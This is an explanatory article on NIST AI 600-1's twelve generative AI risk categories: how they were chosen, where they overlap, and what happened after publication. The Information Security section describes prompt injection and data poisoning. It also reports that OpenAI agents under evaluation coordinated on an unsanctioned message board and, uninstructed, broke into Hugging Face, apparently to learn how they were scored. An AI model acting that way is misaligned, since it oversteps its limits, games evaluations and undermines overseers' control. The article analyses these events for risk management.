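# The Twelve Generative AI Risk Categories in NIST AI 600-1

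## How and why NIST chose the twelve risks

NIST AI 600-1 is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or other content. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, published it on 26 July 2024. NIST develops measurements, guidelines and shared vocabulary that companies and other agencies may choose to adopt, but it does not regulate AI companies.

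NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), or the Profile for short, supplements the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. The AI RMF is NIST's general method for managing risk in organisations that build or use any kind of AI. It has four functions: Govern (who is responsible, under what policies), Map (what a system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (how likely and how bad) and Manage (what to do about it). A profile applies those functions to one setting or technology. The Profile applies them to generative AI across all industries, and deals mainly with foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and reuse in many products.

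"Risk" has a set meaning in the AI RMF: a combined measure of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The Profile names twelve, in this order:

1. CBRN Information or Capabilities (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons)
2. Confabulation (false output that a system presents with confidence)
3. Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content
4. Data Privacy
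5. Environmental Impacts
6. Harmful Bias or Homogenization (the latter meaning output that is too uniform)
7. Human-AI Configuration (how people relate to a system and rely on it)
8. Information Integrity (whether people can trust the information in circulation)
9. Information Security
10. Intellectual Property
11. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content
12. Value Chain and Component Integration (data, models and software from outside suppliers)

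The order is alphabetical. CBRN weapons come first because of their initial letter, and the numbers imply no ranking.

### From the executive order to the final text

President Biden ordered the Profile in section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023. He directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. That section left the choice of risks to NIST.

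Some of the work had already begun in NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online group with more than 2,500 members in April 2024, according to the Department of Commerce. NIST limited the group to four topics: governance, content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed), testing before deployment, and the disclosure of incidents. These are all things an organisation can do, rather than harms. NIST acknowledges that they explain the emphasis of the Profile's suggested actions, but they are much less helpful in explaining its list of risks.

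On 21 December 2023 NIST also published a request for information. It wrote on its page about the assignment that it planned to combine the answers with the working group's output in a draft. NIST released the draft on 29 April 2024 and gave the public until 2 June to comment (NIST, 2024). It received about 80 submissions. Its list of commenters includes OpenAI, Microsoft, the American Bankers Association, three music industry bodies, Queer in AI, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 states. NIST published the final text less than eight weeks after the deadline.

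Accounts of the draft disagree about how many risks it contained. The Department of Commerce announced 13 risks and more than 400 actions. A summary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, lists and defines 12 risks. DiAngelo (2024), in *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance*, independently counted 12 as well. The department did not itemise its 13 risks, so a miscount is the most likely explanation.

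The number of risks therefore stayed the same between April and July, but content moved between them. The draft wording below comes from Sheppard Mullin's reproduction.

| Draft name | Final name | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Adds design capabilities to information |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Takes in hateful, disparaging and stereotyping content |
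| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Gives up hate speech; adds the amplification of historical and systemic bias |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Counts operating models as well as training them |
| Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration | Drops misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and misuse by humans |
| Intellectual Property | Intellectual Property | Adds a reference to fair use |

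The largest of these changes split "Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization" in two. NIST moved hate speech, which a developer can look for in single outputs, into the category for violent and inciting material. The remaining category covers patterns that appear only across many outputs, such as worse performance in some languages than in others. The list of actions shrank far more than the list of risks. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the release that accompanied the final text, lists 12 risks and "just over 200 actions", about half the number of actions in the draft.

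Some of the edits match commenters' requests. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected that discussion of environmental risk focused on training and neglected the energy models use after training. The final definition covers both. BSA (2024), a software industry association, wanted NIST to allow full legal use of data for training, including copyrighted material. The draft definition of the intellectual property risk referred to use without authorisation or "in an infringing manner", but the final version instead mentions fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. NIST did not say whose comments, if anyone's, prompted either edit.

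Other requests had less effect. The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank, asked NIST to prioritise elections and democratic processes. NIST did not give them their own category, but action GV-1.3-006 includes "impacts on democratic processes" among the reasons for an organisation to reconsider its risk tolerance.

NIST answered one objection in a footnote to the Profile. Commenters had complained that "hallucination" and "fabrication", the popular words for false output, attribute human characteristics to machines. NIST agreed that such language is itself a risk. It kept "confabulation", which is also borrowed from psychiatry.

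### What a risk needed to get on the list

NIST included only risks that were unique to generative AI or made worse by it, and for which empirical evidence already existed.

The "made worse" criterion matters more than the "unique" one, because people were forging images and leaking personal data long before chatbots. NIST acknowledges that supplier risks also affect traditional AI and other digital technologies. It still lists them because the training data may be too large for humans to vet, developers reuse a small number of foundation models very widely, and generative AI may end up inside so many other devices and services. On energy, it cites a study in which generative tasks, such as summarising text, used more energy than classifying text. NIST gives less support for including automation bias, the habit of deferring too much to machines, citing only the technology's complexity and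 growing reliability.

Two advocacy groups doubted that generative AI should have its own list of risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) warned in its response to the request for information that too narrow a focus on generative AI could encourage piecemeal risk management and cause organisations to overlook key risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) recommended treating generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF. NIST partly addressed these concerns by telling organisations that the AI RMF's actions already apply to generative AI and that the Profile's actions are additional. The concern about overlooked risks still applies to organisations that use the twelve categories without reading the AI RMF.

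The evidence test is the more contested rule. NIST limited the Profile to risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written, and left out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. It gave the rule a single sentence and no explicit defence. The surrounding text nevertheless contains most of an argument for it:

1. Risk combines likelihood and severity, so an organisation needs some estimate of both.
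2. Estimates are difficult even for known harms, because outsiders can see little of the training data and the science of AI measurement is immature.
3. For a harm that nobody has observed, an estimate of likelihood would be close to guesswork.
4. Organisations may want to spend their limited resources in proportion to likelihood and severity, and guesswork would misdirect them.
5. NIST can add risks in later editions as evidence arrives, so an omission need not be permanent.

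NIST's argument depends on the third premise, which NIST does not state and which is open to challenge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with AI that surpasses human abilities, warned in *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) that nobody should assume a risk is small because it is hard to measure. By NIST's own definition, a harm of uncertain likelihood can still be a large risk if its consequences are grave enough. Leaving such a harm off the list is also a guess, because it in effect sets the likelihood at zero.

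The fifth premise depends on how quickly NIST revises the Profile. NIST can redraft only after researchers have observed a harm, studied it and published their findings, while developers release new models every few months. In July 2026, two years after the Profile came out, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Under a rule that requires evidence of such conduct, NIST will publish guidance only after the first cases. The objection is weaker for slow, common harms such as biased output, where early cases do limited damage and soon provide plenty of data.

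MIRI mainly asked NIST to add a thirteenth category for misalignment, which MIRI defined as risks that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviours "do not align with human values, intentions, or expectations". The draft had included misalignment under Human-AI Configuration, but MIRI argued that it needs different measurements and precautions and can arise without any human interaction. NIST created no new category and deleted the reference to misalignment from the definition of Human-AI Configuration. In its response to the earlier request for information, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024) wanted developers to set thresholds for responding to dangerous capabilities in CBRN, cyber and model autonomy. The Profile has categories for CBRN and cyber but none for autonomy.

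MIRI anticipated the objection that these risks were speculative, and replied that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic actively monitor them and that leading academics had raised concerns. This shows that informed people were worried, but NIST was asking for stronger evidence. MIRI also acknowledged that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. Its better argument was the example of sycophancy, in which language models of the day told users what they seemed to want to hear instead of being straightforwardly honest. Researchers had already documented that behaviour, so at least part of the proposed category could have met NIST's standard.

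### Why CBRN is on the list

CBRN fits the evidence test badly. NIST excluded speculative risks from future systems, and on a strict reading it had reason to exclude this one. Its description of the risk begins "In the future", and it reports that language models had given minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine provides. It adds that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities in question.

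Commenters disagreed on the point. Hugging Face agreed that the realistic threat was low, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, but it supported monitoring and did not ask NIST to drop the entry. An anonymous commenter on the forum post *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* complained that the draft was far too relaxed. The commenter pointed out that NIST had relied on a study by the research institute RAND that covered only models offered over an API, an online interface that lets people use a model without getting a copy of it. The comment carries no authority, but the question about the study's scope is reasonable.

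The entry would qualify under a looser reading of the rule, because researchers had run experiments on the question and so an evidence base existed, though most of it was reassuring. But researchers had also run experiments on misalignment, so the same reading would include that too.

The executive order better explains why CBRN was included. Biden's order defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design or acquire CBRN weapons, and section 4.4 is devoted to AI and CBRN threats. NIST quotes the definition in the Profile's first footnote but leaves out the part about weapons. On the day the Profile came out, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, also released draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, and NIST's announcement gives biological weapons as its first example. The order's influence is an inference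 from the government's priorities, because NIST's description of the CBRN risk does not cite the order as a reason. NIST may instead have included CBRN because of its severity, since a mass-casualty weapon can be a large risk even if its use is unlikely. In that case, NIST should have explained why severity did not also count in favour of including misalignment.

### Why the categories overlap

NIST labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. Environmental Impacts is an outcome, Data Privacy is something that can be harmed, and Value Chain and Component Integration is a source of risk. Because the labels are of different kinds, the categories inevitably overlap. For example, if a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person and a newspaper prints it, the output is a confabulation. It is also a privacy harm, because NIST counts damaging inferences about a person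 even when they are false, and it becomes an information integrity problem once the story spreads.

NIST had asked commenters whether to sort the list into groups, according to DiAngelo. The final text does so only in footnote 5, as one option that organisations might use, drawing in part on the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The groups are:

- technical or model risks: Confabulation, dangerous recommendations, Data Privacy, Value Chain and Component Integration, and Harmful Bias and Homogenization
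- misuse by humans: CBRN, Data Privacy, Human-AI Configuration, obscene content, Information Integrity and Information Security
- ecosystem or societal risks: Data Privacy, environmental risk and Intellectual Property

Data Privacy appears in all three. A model can leak personal data through a malfunction, a criminal can extract it deliberately, and the collection of training data affects whole populations. The footnote lists Human-AI Configuration under misuse, which is odder because the final definition is about over-reliance and emotional attachment. That placement fits the draft definition, which included "abuse, misuse, and unsafe repurposing by humans". The footnote also still uses the draft name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", so NIST probably wrote it before settling the definitions.

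These unresolved issues matter in practice because the categories also serve as tags. NIST attaches one or more of them to every suggested action, so that an organisation worried about Information Security, for example, can find the relevant steps. Action GV-1.4-002, on acceptable-use policies, has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve. GV-1.3-001, on sorting systems into risk tiers, lists emotional entanglement and new security vulnerabilities among the factors to consider, but it has neither the Human-AI Configuration nor the Information Security tag. Anyone filtering by either category would miss it.

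In 2025 WIRED reported on an unpublished red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relayed the story, some of the categories in NIST's framework proved too vaguely defined to be useful in practice. Overlap between categories need not be a fault in a checklist, where it is better to catch a problem twice than to miss it, but it makes testing harder because testers must decide what counts as a failure and record it consistently.

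### The list's standing since 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed NIST to write the Profile. The revocation did not withdraw the Profile, which had never been binding.

In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration said government policy should not interfere with free speech, and that the AI federal agencies buy should reflect truth and not a social agenda. The instruction names the AI RMF and not the Profile. Deleting the same terms from the Profile would change little in the twelve definitions, which use "mis-information" once and the other terms not at all, but deleting the topics would threaten Information Integrity, Harmful Bias or Homogenization, and Environmental Impacts.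 The case against such a cut could be argued from NIST's own rule, because NIST included those categories on the basis of evidence, such as a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market, and the White House did not claim in the plan that the evidence was wrong.

A September 2026 order replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. NIST's main AI page, online since 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*. As of 30 September 2026, its menu still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, along with a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

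The Profile now has some legal weight at state level. In 2024, Sheppard Mullin noted that a proposed state law would give companies a defence if they followed a recognised risk framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 goes further and cites the Profile by title. Under the Act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of the Profile or with another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the "most recent version", any change NIST makes to the twelve categories would also change what a company in Texas can rely on in court.

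## Weapons, cyberattacks, and dangerous or abusive content

A company hoping to rely on the Texas defence needs to know what each category covers. Four mainly cover things people might deliberately use a model to obtain: weapons knowledge, help with hacking, incitement and abusive images.

### CBRN Information or Capabilities (category 1)

NIST defines this risk as easier access to, or synthesis of, "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons or other dangerous materials. "Synthesis" here means combining information. Much of this knowledge is already public, and NIST is concerned that a chatbot could find it, combine it and explain it to someone with no scientific training.

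An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and the effect of a chatbot depends on which of these is hardest to get. A better chatbot could raise the risk considerably if most would-be attackers fail for lack of information, but if they fail at the laboratory work, it matters only as far as it can coach them through that work.

NIST discusses biological design tools separately. These are specialised AI systems, trained on scientific data, that help researchers with chemical and biological design. They could also help malicious users design new harmful agents, which text-based chatbots do less well. The distinction between these tools and chatbots has since become less clear. OpenAI now has GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research, and sponsors access to it for trusted developers of biodefence tools.

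The category for chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks is almost entirely about biology and chemistry. NIST says nothing specific about nuclear or radiological weapons, and the two human trials it cites both concern biological threats.

The first was RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in which 12 teams of three role-played attackers and each wrote a plan for a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

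Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to act on. One model refused many detailed questions, while the other answered more freely but its users had to do a lot of fact-checking.

Results from three extra teams, all with access to a model, suggest that the people mattered more than the model. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. A team skilled at getting around models' restrictions scored highest, at 5.24, but its plan didn't go through the joint review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team got its biology mainly from published papers.

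With only twelve teams, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from using a model. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. Participants had five hours to complete five written research tasks, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model. Average accuracy on a 10-point scale was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, but OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of 100 people could have detected only very large effects. The difference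 between experts and students is hard to interpret because only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

NIST's conclusion of minimal help is closer to RAND's result than to OpenAI's, which OpenAI called inconclusive and "at most a mild uplift." Both trials tested only what people could write down. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which began working with OpenAI on biological risk in 2024, pointed out the same limit in the earlier GPT-4 experiments.

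*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical tasks relevant to work with viruses. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. For these novices, practical skill was still the main obstacle. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Today's models are also much stronger than those of mid-2025.

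Developers had become less confident by then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help novices with CBRN weapons. A month later OpenAI expected its forthcoming models to reach the "high" level of biological risk in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). In July it began treating its ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. Both companies called these steps precautions and did not claim to have proof of the risk. OpenAI wrote that it was not "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. This is nearly the opposite of NIST's evidence test, and it is the better rule for a harm this severe.

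### Information Security (category 9)

Category 9 covers two risks. Generative AI makes it easier to attack computer systems, for example by finding and exploiting flaws automatically or by helping to write malware and phishing messages. AI systems are also new targets themselves. An attacker might put a system out of service, steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or tamper with its code or training data.

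NIST describes three attacks of the second kind:

- In direct prompt injection, someone enters text crafted to make a system behave in ways its operator did not intend.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker never uses the system. They plant instructions in material it is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, and the system may follow them as if they came from its user.
- In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data used to train a model in order to change what it later does.

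NIST AI 600-1, published in 2024, cited reports that language models could already discover some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. It also noted that security researchers had shown how indirect prompt injection against AI systems could steal proprietary data or run malicious code on someone else's machine.

NIST has since covered both halves of category 9 in more detail in other documents. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, divides the subject into securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The first and third match the two halves of category 9. Using AI for defence is a benefit, so it doesn't belong in a list of risks, but it depends on the same skill as the attacks, because software that finds flaws can help whoever runs it. In August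 2026 NIST asked for advice on adapting its National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, to AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

The biggest addition concerns agents, AI systems that act as well as produce text. Prompt injection is more serious for an agent because a planted instruction can lead to a deleted file or a payment, not just a bad answer. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI already included agent security as one topic among several, according to an OECD summary. The draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), released on 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index. It classifies attacks by machine learning method, life cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Comments are open until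 18 December.

The most serious AI security incident of 2026 had no attacker in the usual sense, so it does not fit well into a classification based on attackers' goals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, although no human had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Cotra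 called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended behaviour by agents, according to Defense One (2026).

Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research noted two matters outside this scope: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI had described both in a conference presentation.

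The Hugging Face incident fits the first half of category 9, which mentions the "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". The compromise of OpenAI's own systems arguably fits the second half. But the definition refers to "lowered barriers" and "targeted cyberattacks", which suggests a person who wants to attack something and now finds it easier. An organisation that took this literally would guard against malicious users and inputs, but might never consider what its own agents could do without either.

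Three months later, NIST, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave this kind of event a separate name. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight set by their operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that obeys a planted prompt falls outside the definition because the attacker gave the instruction.

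The agencies explain in a footnote that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was. The agents were in a hacking evaluation, but the break-in was still uninstructed because nobody had directed them to attack that company. Category 9 would not cover control incidents unrelated to cybersecurity, such as an agent making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission.

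Among other voluntary measures, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to give agents only the access they need, restrict communication between them, and be able to shut them down quickly. They also advise organisations to record near misses. Several of these are ordinary security measures, but here they protect outsiders from the organisation's own software.

An attack with no human attacker to prosecute also raises the question of who is responsible. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

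### Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content (category 3)

This category covers four kinds of output: violent, threatening or radicalising material; encouragement of self-harm; recommendations to break the law; and hateful, disparaging or stereotyping content. The draft had placed the last of these in its bias category. NIST argues that generative AI can produce such material more easily and on a larger scale than other technologies.

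NIST's evidence in 2024 mostly concerned weak safeguards. Some models had produced usable instructions for dangerous or unethical behaviour. Developers restricted what their models would answer, but users could still get harmful responses by using unfamiliar or less explicit prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. NIST also cited studies in which people told chatbots about mental health problems and reacted badly when the reply was unhelpful.

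In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show how often ChatGPT's replies made things worse. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and given him information about methods. If the allegation is right, the case falls under category 3.

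Dangerous instructions are harder to classify because they could fall under three categories. The simplest rule is to sort them by subject. Help with a chemical weapon belongs in category 1, help with breaking into a network in category 9, and help with burglary or fraud in category 3. Conventional explosives are a borderline case. They are not CBRN weapons, which suggests category 3, but category 1 also covers "other dangerous materials", and NIST does not say how broad that phrase is.

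The choice of category affects testing. In action GV-1.3-003, NIST tells organisations to plan tests for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models. The action is tagged with categories 1 and 9 but not 3, so a team that files hacking instructions under dangerous content could overlook it. The tests also differ. Testers of categories 1 and 9 need to know whether the output would work, because a wrong answer about a weapon is usually less dangerous than a right one. For dangerous content such as encouragement to commit suicide, the output is harmful whether or not it is accurate.

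A single conversation can involve more than one category. Jailbreaking often works by direct prompt injection, which falls under Information Security, while the resulting threat or racist tirade falls under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content (category 3). Using both tags is helpful because fixing the weakness and removing the content are separate jobs.

NIST worded the hate speech risk cautiously, as "difficulty controlling public exposure" to hateful content. Most such speech is legal in the United States. In action GV-1.4-001, NIST asks for policies to prevent child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and content that violates the law. The action is tagged category 3, but NIST leaves the treatment of lawful hate speech to each organisation.

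### Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content (category 11)

Category 11 covers only obscene, degrading or abusive images that can cause harm, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made or shared without their consent. Sexually abusive text about a real person falls outside the definition, though it may fit category 3.

NIST says that by 2024, websites, apps and custom models for making intimate images of people without their consent had moved from niche forums to mainstream online businesses. It linked these images to worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts among the people depicted, who are disproportionately women and sexual minorities.

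Synthetic images of child abuse cause harm even if they show no real child. For example, NIST says they take up investigators' time. Police who receive a realistic image have to work out whether there is a child to rescue, which delays the search for real victims.

Training data may also contain images of real victims. NIST cited a Stanford investigation that found hundreds of known child abuse images in datasets commonly used to train image generators. Removing them spares those children a further use of their images, but a capable model can produce abusive images even after training on clean data. Developers therefore need to control what a model can generate as well as what it is trained on.

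President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, after the Profile came out. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can take action against those that do not.

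The Act covers publishing an image or threatening to publish it. It does not punish someone for only making an image, and it places no duty on the developer of the model that made it. It protects identifiable people, so it does not cover images of children who do not exist. Prosecutors can bring charges over those images under an older federal obscenity law, which does not require the child to be real. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed, on constitutional grounds, a charge under that law against a man for possessing AI-generated abuse images at home. The judge allowed charges of producing and distributing the images to go ahead.

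NIST does not explain why these images have their own category when category 3 already covers harmful content. The best reason is that incitement does most of its damage through what the audience goes on to do, whereas an intimate image made without consent wrongs the person in it even if viewers do nothing. NIST's labels support this reading, since they link category 11 to privacy and fairness as well as safety, but category 3 only to safety, security and resilience. Separate categories also make practical sense because a tester can lawfully ask a model for a hateful speech, but generating child abuse images can be a crime even in a test.

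The boundary between categories 3 and 11 is least clear around the word "degrading". A racist caricature with no sexual content fits category 11 because it is degrading and category 3 because it stereotypes. It fits better in category 3, because the reasons for a separate category 11 apply poorly to an image that need not depict a real person and is usually legal.

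## False and biased output, and how people rely on AI

The next four categories can apply even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot in Swahili how much of a medicine to give a child, and it gives a wrong answer that sounds certain. This is a confabulation (category 2). If the system makes such mistakes more often in Swahili than in English, the error also belongs under Harmful Bias or Homogenization (category 6). The nurse doesn't check the dose because the chatbot has been right for months, and this over-reliance falls under Human-AI Configuration (category 7). The clinic then prints the dose in a leaflet and websites copy it, which spreads false information and so falls under Information Integrity (category 8).

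### Confabulation (category 2)

NIST defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. Its longer description covers three forms. The content may be factually wrong, such as an incorrect dose. It may depart from the prompt or the source material, as when a summary of a patient's notes adds an allergy that the notes don't mention. This would be a confabulation even if the patient had the allergy, because the user asked for a summary of the notes. The content may also contradict something the system produced earlier in the same conversation.

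NIST's confabulation category also includes invented reasoning and citations, which can make a wrong answer look well supported, and a chatbot's false claim to be human. The category mostly concerns text, since people who ask for a picture or a song often want something made up.

NIST traces the problem to how generative models work. A language model produces text that approximates the statistical patterns of its training data, typically by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why this leads to confident errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. But a model that has learned the form of sentences about birthdays can still fill in a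 date, and a wrong date reads as fluently as the right one.

The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from an easier task, judging whether a given sentence is valid. It shows that a model's rate of invalid output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that task. For facts without a pattern, the share that appears exactly once in the training data gives a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, because when many facts turn up only once in a sample, many others probably didn't turn up at all. The result holds even if the training data contains no errors, and it applies to any model that closely fits the distribution of language, not only to models that predict the next word.

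Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess confidently because of how the field scores its tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does.

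If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9*k* on average, which is negative once *k* exceeds one ninth. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence level *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is one point for 50 percent confidence and nine points for 90 percent. (For 75 percent, the paper prints a penalty of two, but its formula gives three.) Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong, and only one could give any credit for "I don't know".

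Human feedback during training can also encourage a model to make things up. Raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a model can earn more reward for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting that it doesn't know.

Whether developers could eliminate confabulation depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a failure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply to such arguments that a model could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know". Both can be right, because "I don't know" doesn't match the truth either, but a nurse who asks a model for a dose is much better off with that answer than with a wrong dose.

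Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures their tendency to guess on a broad set of factual questions. The rates below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Published | Rate of wrong guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
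| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

These rates are the share of questions a model gave a wrong answer to instead of declining, counting only those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of all the questions correctly, so it answered about 5 percent wrongly and declined about 37 percent.

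The published scores fit a rule that deducts one point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Opus would win if only correct answers counted, but the penalty for wrong answers puts it behind Carbon, which scored 54. Counting only correct answers rewards guessing, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. The scores also show that the most knowledgeable model isn't necessarily the safest one to ask about a child's medicine.

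### Information Integrity (category 8)

NIST's definition of information integrity, taken from a 2022 White House roadmap for researchers, covers the whole range of information and the "associated patterns of its creation, exchange, and consumption in society". High-integrity information separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference, and makes uncertainty clear. People can trace it to its source, verify it, and judge when it will go out of date. The risk is that generative AI makes it easier to produce and spread content without these qualities.

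NIST distinguishes misinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone produces or shares without meaning to deceive, from disinformation, which is intended to deceive or harm people. Confabulations contribute directly to misinformation, but they can also end up in propaganda.

A tester can find a confabulation by checking one answer against the facts, but one output isn't enough to assess information integrity (category 8), which concerns what a population can reasonably trust. If a nurse notices that a model has given the wrong dose and ignores it, category 8 doesn't apply. Trust can also suffer when the content is true. For example, once people know that video is easy to fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

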